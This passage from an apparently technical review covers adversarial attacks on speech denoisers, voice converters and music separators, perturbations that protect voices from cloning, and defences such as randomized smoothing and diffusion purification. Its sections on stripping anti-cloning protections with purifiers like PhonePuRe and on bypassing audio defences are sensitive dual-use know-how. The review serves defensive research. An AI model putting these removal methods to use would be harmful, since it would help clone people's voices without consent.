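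The noise also differs in loudness, since VSMask's is often audible while Takahashi and colleagues and Schwarzer and colleagues kept theirs very faint. A fair comparison would compute the noise on a single surrogate in both cases, keep it equally hard to hear, and report the change in the output as a share of the white-box change. It should also include converters without a standard speaker encoder. If protection transferred just as well to those, the shared encoder would not explain the transfer.

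### Speech that nobody has spoken yet

An attacker who doesn't know what the speaker will say next could use a universal perturbation, a fixed piece of noise that works whatever the person says. Schwarzer and colleagues looked for an inaudible one that would disrupt a denoiser. They made the attack easier by using the same room and background noise for every sentence.

The noise had to stay inaudible in every sentence, so in each cell of the spectrogram the team used the lowest masking threshold among the sentences. If a vowel in one sentence could hide 40 dB of noise and a pause in another could hide only 10 dB, the limit is 10 dB. The background noise alone therefore has to mask the universal noise, which made the denoised speech only slightly worse.

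An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech would have to delay the audio long enough to compute the adversarial noise, or know the speech in advance. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that emergency services and air traffic controllers use many standard phrases. But their attack is tailored to one recording, and two controllers won't say the same clearance with the same voice and timing. A prerecorded evacuation message would be an easier target.

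#### Predicting the perturbation

VSMask protects live speech from cloning by predicting which perturbation the next moment will need:

1. When the person starts to speak, VSMask adds a universal perturbation that covers the first 1.65 seconds. Wang and colleagues compute it beforehand from many short clips of that person's speech.
2. Meanwhile, a neural network receives the first 1.25 seconds and predicts a perturbation 0.4 seconds long. VSMask adds it to the speech 0.4 seconds later.
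3. VSMask moves its window forward by 0.4 seconds and predicts the next piece.

The calculation takes about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary processor, so it finishes in time. The network needs training for each speaker, which takes less than five minutes on a powerful graphics card. To make the noise less noticeable, VSMask keeps it weaker between 1.6 and 4 kHz, where hearing is most sensitive.

The table shows how many AdaIN-VC clones the verifier accepted when the protector knew the model. The ranges cover conversions within and between genders.

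| Added to the speech | Clones accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.0–93.2% |
| Random noise | 81.5–89.0% |
| One universal perturbation, repeated | 8.6–12.5% |
| VSMask | 0% |
| Perturbation computed from the whole recording | 0% |

VSMask's predicted perturbation worked better than the random noise and the repeated perturbation, even though its amplitude limit was lower. Even the repeated perturbation stopped most clones, in contrast to the failure with denoisers. One difference is that VSMask's noise doesn't have to be inaudible. About 60% of the answers from 25 listeners described it as imperceptible or negligible, and more than 90% as at least acceptable. It probably also helps that a speaker embedding is supposed to stay the same whatever the person says, so the protector can aim for the same change in every sentence.

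Live attacks on recognisers use both universal perturbations and prediction. Wang and colleagues cite universal perturbations that make a speech recogniser output a chosen text such as "yes" or "no". These work best on short recordings. Wang and colleagues took the design of their predictive network from VoiceCamo, which attacks live speech recognition. Xie and colleagues instead use a language model to guess the coming words.

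*ClearMask* (2025) describes a newer method that protects speech without adding noise. Its live version, LiveMask, applies a universal frequency filter and artificial reverberation to the speech. According to the paper's abstract, the protection also works on unseen cloning models and commercial services.

### Rooms, loudspeakers and compression

A room adds echoes to everything that a microphone picks up. Engineers describe them with a room impulse response r, the sound that arrives after a very short click. The microphone then receives

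r ∗ (y + b + δ),

where y is the speech, b the background noise, δ the perturbation and ∗ the operation that adds the echoes. Schwarzer and colleagues simulated this for their denoisers. The attack is harder than before because the noise has to be inaudible after the room has changed it. The attacker can't simply turn down the cells that are too loud and has to search for a δ whose echoes also stay within the limit.

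The team had to loosen the limit by 6 dB, which caused a slight crackle. Three of the four denoisers still failed, and FullSubNet+ again resisted the attack because its gradients were unstable. The attack also worked with impulse responses from real rooms. When the background noise was at most 30 dB quieter than the speech, the denoisers' output scored more than 0.4 STOI points lower than their input.

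These simulations favour the attacker because the attacker knows the exact impulse response. They also send the speech and the perturbation along the same path, as if both came from one loudspeaker. Real equipment adds distortion, automatic volume control and compression, any of which could weaken the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues tested VSMask in a real room. A person read aloud at about 75 decibels while a laptop half a metre away played the perturbation and an iPhone one metre away recorded both. The verifier accepted none of the clones made from recordings with the perturbation at 50 decibels, but it accepted most of those made from recordings with white noise at the same volume. The background noise was only 40 decibels, so people in the room would probably hear the perturbation whenever the speaker paused. VSMask also needs a new filter for every room, and the team tested it in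 only one room.

SongBsAb needed no such preparation. Chen and colleagues played protected vocals through three loudspeakers and recorded them with two phones from two metres away in a fairly quiet room. The protection still reduced successful conversions by 85% to 92%, depending on the devices. However, the team reports no results for unprotected vocals recorded the same way. Poor recordings are harder to convert, so the room and the phones may have caused part of the reduction.

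Compression matters even when no loudspeaker is involved, because music services compress the songs they distribute. Chen and colleagues tested several levels of MP3 and AAC compression, added noise and a purification method. In the worst case, SongBsAb still reduced successful imitations of the voice by more than 52% and successful copies of the lyrics by more than 51%. Here too, the processing itself makes conversion harder, so measuring the perturbation's own effect requires a comparison with unprotected songs compressed in the same way.

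## Defending converters and separators, compared with defending recognisers

Researchers developed most of the known defences against adversarial audio to protect recognisers. These defences discard detail that a recogniser doesn't need, or run it several times and choose the most common answer. Both methods are harder to apply to converters and separators because their output is sound. Listeners notice missing detail, and two output waveforms are almost never identical, so there is rarely a most common one to choose.

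A defence may also stop working once the attacker learns about it. A fair test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and accounts for it when searching for the perturbation.

### Transforming the input and comparing the results

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara et al., 2021) transcribes each recording twice, once unchanged and once after a transformation such as filtering, and reports an attack if the two transcripts differ by too many characters. An adversarial perturbation depends on fine details of the waveform, so a small change to the recording often ruins the attack but leaves the transcript of ordinary speech about the same.

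When attackers tried to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase without knowing about the defence, all five transformations detected the attack with at least 95% accuracy. Adaptive attackers, who knew about the defence, searched for noise that produced the phrase both with and without the transformation. Rounding the samples has no useful gradient, so they computed the gradient as if the rounding changed nothing. Detection accuracy for resampling, rounding and filtering fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Compared with an attack on the undefended recogniser, the noise had to be about 1 dB louder for filtering, 9 dB for rounding and 13 dB for resampling.

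Two other transformations were harder to defeat. One reduces the recording to a coarse spectrogram without phase and rebuilds a waveform from it. The other, linear predictive coding, models speech as noise passing through a filter that represents the vocal tract, and resynthesises the speech from that model. When the loudest sample of the perturbation was 29 dB below that of the speech, detection was still 95.5% accurate with the first and 86% with the second. To defeat them, the attackers had to raise the perturbation to about 15 and 17 dB below the speech, respectively, which made it clearly audible.

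Defenders still use simple transformations. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* lists rounding, compression, smoothing, added noise and filtering among the defences for people who don't know how the attacker made the perturbation. Defences of this kind can fail. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked speech tokenisers in 2026, cleaned the altered speech with a neural denoiser, and the word error rate measured with Whisper was still 97%.

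#### What changes for sound

Hussain and colleagues resample recordings down to 6,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 3 kHz. A recogniser can still transcribe the words, but a music separator would return dull vocals and almost no cymbals. An operator could avoid this by using the resampled recording only for the comparison and delivering the separator's output for the original recording.

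Comparing the outputs for the original and transformed inputs is harder with a separator than with a recogniser. Ordinary speech often gives the same transcript both times, but a separator's two outputs always differ a little. If the transformation changes the phase, the SDR between them can be poor even without an attack. The operator would need a measure that is unaffected by harmless differences and a threshold based on many ordinary recordings.

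A voice converter's output is supposed to have the same voice as the reference recording, so a defender can compare the two with an independent speaker verification model. Recognisers lack this check, and separators have no equally good one. A separator's outputs should add up to the mixture, but they still do if an attack moves the drums into the vocal track.

The operator also needs a plan for when the system detects an attack. A voice assistant can ask the user to repeat the command. A hearing aid can't stop working, but it could switch off its enhancer and play the sound unprocessed. In the listening study by Schwarzer and colleagues, people could follow the altered recordings reasonably well until the denoiser processed them, so this fallback should preserve most of the words.

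### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of a recording, runs the recogniser on each and returns the most common label. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much either. This gives a mathematical guarantee. If a share p of the copies receives the winning label, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

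R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. With p = 84%, R is about σ. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a limited number of copies.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested randomized smoothing on short spoken commands and environmental sounds. The typical guarantee covered only perturbations 66 to 91 dB below the recording, depending on the noise level and the type of sound. The attacks on music separators used noise 37 dB below the music, which, relative to the recording, is at least 28 times the amplitude the typical guarantee covered.

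The guarantee covers only perturbations much quieter than the added noise. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, so random noise has a total norm of about σ√16,000, or 126σ. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the guarantee covers perturbations only up to a norm of 3.2σ, which is 32 dB lower. For a five-second clip the gap is 39 dB. To guarantee protection against a perturbation 37 dB below a five-second recording, the operator would therefore have to add noise 2 dB louder than the recording, and the copies would then hardly agree.

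A guarantee also covers only changes to the representation of the audio to which the operator adds the noise. Park and colleagues point out that if the operator adds noise to the spectrogram, the guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram but does not directly cover changes to the sound file.

Whole sentences are harder to vote on than single labels. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore voted on each word, using a method called ROVER to align the transcripts in time. Adaptive attackers averaged the gradient over 16 random draws of the noise, but they still needed perturbations ten times as large as without the defence to get even part of the target sentence.

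The vote requires 16 runs of the recogniser and reduces accuracy somewhat. For one model, the word error rate on unaltered speech rose from 5.7% to between 8.1% and 15%, depending on the noise level. For another, which the team had also trained on noisy speech, it stayed between 9% and 12%, compared with 9.7% originally.

### Averaging sound

A separator's operator can average the output waveforms instead of taking a vote. This works well if the outputs line up. If random noise leaks into 16 outputs independently, averaging reduces its power by 12 dB. But outputs that differ in timing partly cancel. Two copies a sixteenth of a millisecond apart cancel completely at 8 kHz, so the average loses its high frequencies first. This should matter less for a mask-based separator, which takes its timing from the mixture, than for a converter whose vocoder generates a new waveform each time. A converter's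 operator could instead average the speaker embeddings and generate the speech only once.

A few extreme values can also distort an average. Olivier and Raj warn that averaging a recogniser's internal scores gives too much weight to the few copies on which the attack works best. A very loud error in one output waveform would distort an average of waveforms in the same way.

#### A limit on how far the output moves

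A guarantee for a separator can't promise an identical output, as it can for a label, but it can limit how far the output moves. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, provide such a limit for any output with a suitable measure of distance. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on many noisy copies of the input.
2. Choose the output whose median distance to the others is smallest, and return it.
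3. Run the model on a new set of noisy copies and measure how far their outputs lie from the chosen one.
4. Find the distance r that covers a certain share of these outputs. The required share grows with the size of the perturbation. If the perturbation's norm equals σ, it is slightly above 84%.
5. Guarantee, with 99% confidence, that no perturbation of that size moves the returned output by more than 3r.

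The result is one of the model's actual outputs, so it isn't blurred, and a few extreme outputs hardly affect which one is chosen. Suppose a separator's r corresponds to an error 20 dB below the vocals. Tripling its amplitude adds 9.5 dB, so an attack could change the normal output only by an error at least 10.5 dB below the vocals. An operator might find that acceptable, but in a five-second speech recording, a perturbation with a norm of σ is 49 dB quieter than the noise the operator adds, so the guarantee would again cover only extremely faint attacks.

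Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, limit the change in an average. If the outputs for the noisy copies have variance C, the average moves by less than ε for any perturbation with a norm below

R = σ · √ln(1 + ε² / C).

If the operator tolerates a change of one standard deviation (ε² = C), R is 0.83σ. A tighter version also uses the gradient of the average. The theorem covers models that output a single number. In the experiment, the model predicted the rotation angle of images of handwritten digits. A separator returns millions of numbers, and limiting each one separately would leave a small chance of error for each.

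Nobody appears to have applied either kind of limit to a separator, an enhancer or a voice converter. Kumar and Goldstein tested theirs on images and sets, and the earlier audio guarantees that Park and colleagues list are for speech and speaker recognition.

### Gaussian noise and unstable gradients in denoisers

Schwarzer and colleagues tested a simpler form of this defence on the four speech denoisers they had attacked. They added Gaussian noise to the altered recording once and ran the denoiser, without averaging. The noise made the output more intelligible, but still less intelligible than it was without an attack. Noise 15 dB below the recording worked better than noise as loud as the recording, which masked the speech as well as the perturbation.

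Noise strong enough to help also harmed the denoisers' normal performance. The attackers also hadn't adapted to this defence. If they had added random noise at every step of their search, as Olivier and Raj did, they might have found a perturbation that still worked despite the noise.

FullSubNet+ resisted the original attack better than the other denoisers because its gradients were unstable. Their norm often exceeded 10³⁰ during the search, which disrupts the calculation even when the attacker limits the size of each step. There may still be harmful perturbations nearby that this kind of search can't find.

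An attacker can also look for adversarial perturbations with a gradient-free search, or by approximating the gradient for the unstable part of the calculation. Perturbations didn't transfer to FullSubNet+, but they didn't transfer between the other denoisers either, so this isn't evidence that FullSubNet+ is especially robust. Unstable gradients are a reason for an operator to test a model again with other methods.

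The failure of attacks to transfer between denoisers suggests another defence. Schwarzer and colleagues propose running several denoisers together or switching between them at random. An attacker who knows all the models could search for one attack that works against them all, so this defence also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

### Purifying the input with a diffusion model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced AudioPure, which cleans a recording before the recogniser receives it. It first adds a little noise to hide the perturbation:

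x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise and a is slightly below 1. A diffusion model trained on ordinary speech then removes the noise in a few steps, three by default. Ideally, the perturbation disappears with it.

The test used recordings of spoken digits, and the attackers computed gradients through the purifier. The recogniser identified 84% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 1% without a defence and at most 1% with simple filters. On unaltered digits, accuracy fell from 100% to 97%. The best number of steps depended on the size of the perturbation. Against the faintest perturbations, one step gave 94% accuracy and ten steps only 67%, because the extra noise also hid the speech. Against perturbations eight times as large, one step failed completely and five steps gave 69%.

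The 84% may be too optimistic. To save memory, Wu and colleagues approximated the gradients with the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024), a study of image purifiers, reports that other researchers have found this method flawed as a test, and that later tests also used too few steps or too few random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an experimental evaluation that found earlier work had overestimated the benefit of diffusion models.

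A small experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the gradient matters. The first attack on an image purifier used a substitute network to approximate the gradient and failed. The second computed the full gradient through a weaker purifier with nine steps. In the later stages of that attack, the classifier still recognised an average of only about 28% of the 64 images it had originally recognised correctly. AudioPure has only three steps by default, so retesting it with full gradients should be practical.

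AudioPure was the best defence in Zhang and colleagues' tests on speech tokenisers, but the word error rate after purification still averaged 21.6% and reached 91.7% in the worst case.

#### What purification removes from sound

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that purifiers for speech recognition aim to recover intelligible speech, while a deepfake detector relies on subtle traces in the sound. It therefore proposes adjusting the strength of purification for each recording, guided by the detector's response.

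Voice converters have a similar problem, because a purifier can preserve every word and still change the voice slightly. That change wouldn't affect a recogniser's output, but a converter would copy it. A purifier for a separator would have to preserve every instrument in the mix, so a model trained on speech is unsuitable.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a less intrusive purifier called DAP, which skips the step of adding noise and runs the denoising steps directly on the altered speech. The purified speech sounds better, but the method takes longer and needs a large collection of adversarial recordings for training. People who clone voices can also use purification to remove protective perturbations.

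### Random sampling as protection

Some speech enhancers are diffusion models, so they contain random noise even without an added defence. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann attacked one that removes noise in 25 steps and compared it with the direct-output enhancer described earlier, which has a similar network.

With the same limits on the perturbation, the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence was 80% for the diffusion model and 20% for the direct model. The attack on the diffusion model therefore mostly failed, even though its noise was 5 dB louder.

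The team also attacked the diffusion model without any limits, changing one setting at a time.

| Version of the diffusion enhancer | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard, 25 steps | 47% |
| Same random noise in every run | 27% |
| 15 steps | 22% |
| 35 steps | 57% |
| Trained with less noise | 69% |
| Trained with more noise | 28% |

Freezing the random noise made the attack more successful, and the quality scores also show this. But randomness explains only part of the protection, because the direct model's error rate without limits was 2%, far below the frozen version's 27%. The long chain of steps probably makes the search harder too. An operator who wants the benefit of the randomness must keep it unpredictable, because someone who knows the random numbers can attack the frozen version.

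#### Averaging over the randomness

An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers can look for a perturbation that works with most of them, by averaging the gradient over K runs:

gradient ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇L(f(x + δ, wₖ)),

where wₖ is the random noise in run k. Makarov and colleagues did not test this. Their standard attack drew new noise at each of its 150 steps, so it did encounter different noise, but each step followed a single noisy estimate of the best direction. With K = 16, the random variation in the gradient would be a quarter as large, for 16 times the computation.

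Such an attacker would probably do better than 47%. The frozen result of 27% roughly indicates how much better, because a perturbation that works for one set of random numbers should be easier to find than one that works for all of them. It isn't a strict limit, since a longer search could improve both attacks. The evidence from other systems is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' test, averaging over more random draws hardly weakened AudioPure, while *ADBM* stresses that an attack needs both enough draws and enough steps.

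Makarov and colleagues measured whether the output contained the attacker's sentence but not whether the original sentence survived, so an output that nobody can understand would count as a failed attack. A hearing-aid user needs the original words, so an operator should also measure the word error rate against them.

### Training on altered recordings

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while training it and teach it to give the correct output anyway. Wu and colleagues' digit recogniser, trained this way, identified 71% of altered digits when the attack used the same type of limit as the training, and 65% when it used a different type. The training takes a lot of computation, especially for speech recognition, where each attack takes many steps. Song and colleagues criticise its use for voice converters for the same reason, and because it protects only against specific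 attacks.

Developers have the correct output for a separator during training because they mix the songs themselves. But a separator has to respond to faint sounds to separate them, whereas a recogniser can ignore a small change completely. Training would have to make the separator less sensitive to adversarial noise without making it miss a quiet backing vocal.

#### A test on voice converters

*Toward Degradation-Robust Voice Conversion* (Huang, Chang and Lee, 2021) compared two ways to make converters more robust to poor recordings. The first puts an existing speech enhancer in front of the converter. The second, denoising training, degrades 60% of the training recordings with noise, echo and missing frequency bands, and trains the converter to reproduce the clean speech.

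Ordinary degradation reduced the share of the converter AdaIN-VC's conversions that a verifier accepted as the right speaker from 85% to 5%. The enhancer Demucs raised the share to 64%, and denoising training raised it to 66%. Another enhancer, MetricGAN+, raised it to only 15%, although its PESQ score was almost as good as that of Demucs. Testing the converted speech is therefore a better way to choose an enhancer than comparing PESQ scores.

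The team then perturbed the reference recordings to make the output sound like somebody else. The table shows the acceptance rates.

| Defence | AdaIN-VC | S2VC |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Attack, no defence | 45.2% | 78.4% |
| Attack, Demucs in front | 79.2% | 86.4% |
| Attack, denoising training | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| Attack, denoising and adversarial training | 76.8% | 80.0% |

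Both defences reversed most of the attack's effect on AdaIN-VC. The attack on S2VC was weak even without a defence, so the S2VC results are little evidence of how well the defences work.

Both defences scored about 79%, but the enhancer's result is weaker evidence because the attackers knew the converter's weights but didn't know that an enhancer would process its input first. Denoising training changes the converter itself, so the attackers in that test apparently knew the model they were attacking. A fair test of the enhancer would compute the gradient through both the enhancer and the converter.

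Such an attack could also do new kinds of damage. For example, if the operator also enhances the content recording, an attacker could make the enhancer output unintelligible speech, as Schwarzer and colleagues did with a Demucs denoiser.

Adversarial training brought no improvement, but the team used a weak version of it. To save time, they chose a fast method that normally takes a single step from a random starting point. Their step was only a fifth of the maximum allowed change, so the converter may have trained mostly on random noise. A stronger attack during training could give a different result.

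*Noise-Robust Voice Conversion by Conditional Denoising Training Using Latent Variables* (2024) reports that enhancers leave artefacts when they remove unfamiliar noise, which harms the conversion, and that denoising training gives less natural speech when the noise differs from the training noise. To address these weaknesses, it proposes giving the converter extra information about the recording's quality and surroundings. Adversarial noise is also unfamiliar, so the same problems could affect converters under attack.

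### The defences by system

The table lists the main tests on each type of system.

| System | Defence | Result | Cost | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Comparing transcripts | Simple transformations failed; the best two required audible noise | A second transcription | Yes |
| Speech recogniser | Word vote over noisy copies | Targeted attacks needed ten times the perturbation | 16 runs, usually more errors | Yes |
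| Digit recogniser | AudioPure | 84% correct under attack | Extra computation, 3 points of accuracy | Yes, with doubtful gradients |
| Digit recogniser | Adversarial training | 65–71% correct under attack | Expensive training | Yes |
| Speech denoisers | Gaussian noise | Partial recovery | Worse normal performance | No |
| Speech enhancer | Diffusion sampling | 80% word error rate against the attacker's sentence, compared with 20% | 25 steps per recording | Partly, without averaging |
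| Voice converter | Enhancer in front | Acceptance rose from 45% to 79% | A second model | No |
| Voice converter | Denoising training | Acceptance rose from 45% to 79% | Retraining | Apparently |

None of these tests involved a music separator. Denoising training looks like the best starting point for defending one, because it needs no extra model when the separator runs and it apparently protected voice converters even against attackers who knew the retrained model. The training recordings would need faint added noise as well as the usual mix of instruments, and the test should use attackers who have the retrained separator's weights.

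## Testing whether protective perturbations survive cleaning

The operator of a speech recogniser cleans recordings to remove an attack. Someone cloning a voice can use the same tools to remove a protective perturbation, so the perturbation has to survive them. Most cloning happens offline, which gives the person doing it time to try several cleaning methods.

### Cleaning protected speech

In *De-AntiFake*, Fan and colleagues tested three protections this way: Huang and colleagues' embedding attack, VoiceGuard and AntiFake. They took five sentences from each of 25 speakers and cloned the voices with three text-to-speech systems (YourTTS, SV2TTS and TorToise) and three voice converters (DiffVC, OpenVoice and SeedVC). Of the 750 clones made from unprotected speech, they kept the 739 that at least one of two verifiers accepted. They then protected the recordings, cleaned them and cloned the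 voices again. They assumed that the cloner doesn't know which protection the speaker used.

The table shows the average share of clones that each of the two verifiers accepted. PhonePuRe is the team's own cleaning method.

| Protection | No cleaning | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 11% / 11% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |
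| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| All three | about 10% | 59.7% / 64.6% | 71.1% / 81.8% |

AudioPure, a defence designed for recognisers, defeated most of the protection. Nine simpler methods, mostly filters, rounding, smoothing and added noise, did much less, with average acceptance staying between 4% and 22%.

Acceptance without cleaning was low partly because Fan and colleagues adjusted the first two protections for each cloning model until the verifiers accepted fewer than about 20% of the clones. Neither worked on SeedVC, which takes information about the voice from the spectrum as well as from its speaker encoder, so the team left SeedVC out of their averages. They ran AntiFake with its default settings. Before any cleaning, the verifiers accepted at most 6% of the clones from the four models whose encoders AntiFake had used, and 33% to 46% of those from OpenVoice and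 SeedVC, whose encoders it had not used.

AntiFake held up best against AudioPure. This doesn't prove that its design is the best, since the three perturbations weren't matched for loudness, and louder ones are harder to remove.

Twenty listeners also made a total of 800 judgements comparing clones with the speakers' real voices. They recognised the speaker in the clone more often after cleaning, and most often after cleaning with PhonePuRe. The team picked the protection and the cloning model at random for each sample, so the results apply to the mix of protections and models, not to any single protection.

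### Why cleaning restores a recogniser better than a converter

Unlike a recogniser, a converter copies any change that the cleaning makes to the voice. Fan and colleagues compared speaker embeddings before and after cleaning and found that cleaning moved the embeddings of different speakers closer together and moved each recording's embedding away from that of the unperturbed original.

They attribute this to the diffusion models inside the cleaners. Running a model for only a few steps leaves part of the perturbation in place, but running it for many steps replaces the details of the recording with typical speech that does not sound like any particular person.

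Cleaning can damage a voice more than the protection does. The clearest example is DualPure, a cleaning method developed for recognising spoken commands. AntiFake protected poorly against SeedVC, and without cleaning the verifiers accepted 33% and 46% of the clones. After cleaning with DualPure, they accepted none. DualPure rebuilds speech from a spectrogram with only 32 frequency bands. This suits a recogniser trained on the same 32 bands, but voice cloning models typically use 80 or more.

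Speaker verification is closer to speech recognition than to voice conversion here, although it also depends on the voice. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports that most of the benefit of diffusion purification comes from adding noise, and less from the slow denoising that follows. Some remaining noise is acceptable in verification as long as the decision is right. Denoising matters more for a voice converter, which needs a natural recording of the right person.

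PhonePuRe is meant to repair the damage with two diffusion models. The first cleans the waveform, much as AudioPure does. The second restores lost detail, guided by the average spectrum of each speech sound in the sentence. The cloner needs a transcript for this guidance, but leaving it out lowered acceptance by only two to three percentage points.

The cloner doesn't need protected recordings to train the second model. After the first stage, protected and unprotected speech have similar embeddings, so the model can learn from pairs of ordinary recordings and their cleaned versions. That is why one cleaner works on several protections. Cleaning takes about 1.4 seconds per second of audio on a workstation graphics card, so a few clips don't take long.

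A cloner might also get better results than these. PhonePuRe uses no information about the cloning model, and Fan and colleagues suggest that training PhonePuRe on perturbations aimed at that model could improve it.

### Protections that anticipate the cleaning

A protector can include the cleaner when searching for a perturbation, to find one that still works after cleaning. Fan and colleagues tried this with Huang and colleagues' method on DiffVC, giving the protector the weights of both the converter and the cleaner. One verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones after cleaning with PhonePuRe, compared with 93.5% in the main test, where the protector had ignored the cleaning.

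The difficulty lies in the gradient. A diffusion cleaner runs a large network many times, and six seconds of speech contain 96,000 samples. Computing the exact gradient through all the steps takes a great deal of memory, and the gradient can vanish or explode on the way. The team therefore used two approximations:

1. They ran the whole cleaner but computed the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged. To allow for the cleaner's randomness, they averaged over up to 15 runs.
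2. They used the adjoint method, which needs less memory, but only for PhonePuRe's first stage.

The first approximation can give a misleading gradient. If a high-frequency change would shift the speaker embedding strongly but the cleaner always removes it, the true gradient for that change is zero, yet a protector following the approximate gradient would make the change larger. The second approximation leaves out the refinement stage's effects. Averaging over more runs made little difference, which suggests that randomness was not the main obstacle.

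The two searches failed on one converter with one protection, but a lasting perturbation may still exist. Other researchers had already criticised the adjoint method for making AudioPure look too strong as a defence of recognisers, and it could also overstate the strength of a cloner's cleaner here. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on image purifiers have succeeded, and suggest processing long recordings in chunks to save memory. For images, *Towards Robust Defense Against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes a protective perturbation designed to survive cleaning.

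The test assumed that the protector knew which cleaner the cloner would use. In practice the protector may not know this, and a better search would not solve that problem.

### Cleaning and adapting to protected songs

Chen and colleagues report that SongBsAb, their protection for singing, survives better. They tested it against cloners who know the method and try to get round it in three ways.

#### Cleaning

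The first cloner processes the protected vocals with MP3 or AAC compression, white noise, or AudioPure with one to ten steps. In the worst case, this lowered the reduction in voice imitations from 88% to 52%. When a cover counted only if it had both the right voice and the right words, the reduction stayed above 87%.

Fan and colleagues measured a larger recovery with AudioPure, about 50 points on average, possibly because they fine-tuned its diffusion model on the kind of read speech they were testing. Chen and colleagues mention no such adaptation to singing, and a model trained on speech may damage sung vowels. The processing may also have spoiled some of the covers. A cloner who trained PhonePuRe on singing could do better, but the SongBsAb tests predate that method.

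#### Running the protection backwards

The second cloner tries to undo the perturbation by optimising in the opposite direction. For the words, the cloner has a speech synthesiser read the true lyrics and moves the vocal's features towards those of that recording. The cloner has no clean recording of the singer's voice to aim at, so Chen and colleagues provided access to a speaker recognition system that could recognise the singer, and allowed 50,000 queries to estimate the gradient.

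SongBsAb still reduced successful covers by 99%. The team considers this cloner stronger than one who only cleans the vocals, but by this measure the cloner did worse than one using the most effective cleaning method. The estimated gradient is imprecise, and the vocal now carries a second perturbation.

#### Retraining the converter

The third cloner modifies the converter rather than the recording, fine-tuning the converter's encoders so that they extract the same features from a protected vocal as from the original. This requires pairs of original and protected vocals, which the cloner could make by running the published SongBsAb code on other singers' songs.

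The table shows how much SongBsAb still reduced successful conversions. "Original training loss" means that the cloner also kept training the encoders to recognise singers and words.

| Fine-tuning of the encoders | Decoder unchanged | Decoder also fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Matching protected to original features | 83.7% | 76.6% |
| The same, plus the original training loss | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Without fine-tuning, the reduction was 100%. The best version of the attack therefore recovered about three conversions in ten. Adding the original training loss helped only when the decoder could adapt too. The added loss changes the encoders' features more, and an unchanged decoder can't decode them correctly.

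Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining protection to the converter's continuous output, which even a weakened perturbation changes slightly. But a change that slight may leave a cover that fans would happily listen to, and this part of the study had no listening test.

#### A mixture of protected and unprotected songs

As mentioned earlier, successful imitations fell by at least 32% when one recording in ten was protected. This is more than averaging the embeddings would suggest. Suppose nine recordings have the same embedding, and the protected one has a cosine similarity of −0.28 to it, the average that SongBsAb achieved. If all the embeddings have the same length, the average of the ten has a similarity of 0.99 to the original. Real recordings of a singer vary more than this, and a small change can make a conversion close to the threshold fail, but the experiment is worth repeating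 with other converters.

A cloner could also train a detector to find and discard the protected songs. Chen and colleagues reply that any detector will miss some, and that an owner could add the detector to the search and fool it as well.

### How hard the other tests were

Claims that a protection "survives purification" refer to very different kinds of cleaning. Xu's paper on Silence-the-Mimic cites *De-AntiFake* but tests Silence-the-Mimic only against rounding to 8 bits, resampling, filtering and rebuilding the waveform from a spectrogram. On FreeVC, the verifier still rejected at least 91.2% of the clones. However, older protections also largely withstood this kind of cleaning in tests by Fan and colleagues. Even the most effective of the four such methods in those tests, rebuilding from a spectrogram, raised average acceptance to only 25% on one verifier and 15% on the other. Xu's result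 is therefore little evidence that Silence-the-Mimic would withstand a diffusion model better than VoiceGuard would.

Jin and colleagues used a stronger tool, a Demucs denoiser, on speech protected with SPEC, a variant of SafeSpeech. The denoiser repaired a little of the damage for some of the 18 cloning models, but most clones remained less natural and less similar to the speaker than clones from clean speech. However, Demucs was trained to remove background noise and echo, not adversarial noise. The clean recordings used for comparison had not gone through Demucs, so the denoiser may have caused part of the remaining difference.

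| Test | Protected material | Strongest cleaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Speech | Rebuilding from a spectrogram | 91% of clones still rejected |
| Jin and colleagues | Speech | Demucs denoiser | Most clones still worse than from clean speech |
| Chen and colleagues | Singing | AudioPure | Voice imitations still reduced by more than 52% |
| Fan and colleagues | Speech | PhonePuRe | 71–82% of clones accepted |

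The protection looks weaker against stronger cleaning, but the studies also differ in their cloning models, recordings and measures, so the table can't show how much of the trend is due to the cleaning. Running PhonePuRe on recordings protected by SPEC and Silence-the-Mimic would help to find out.

### Newer cleaners and protections

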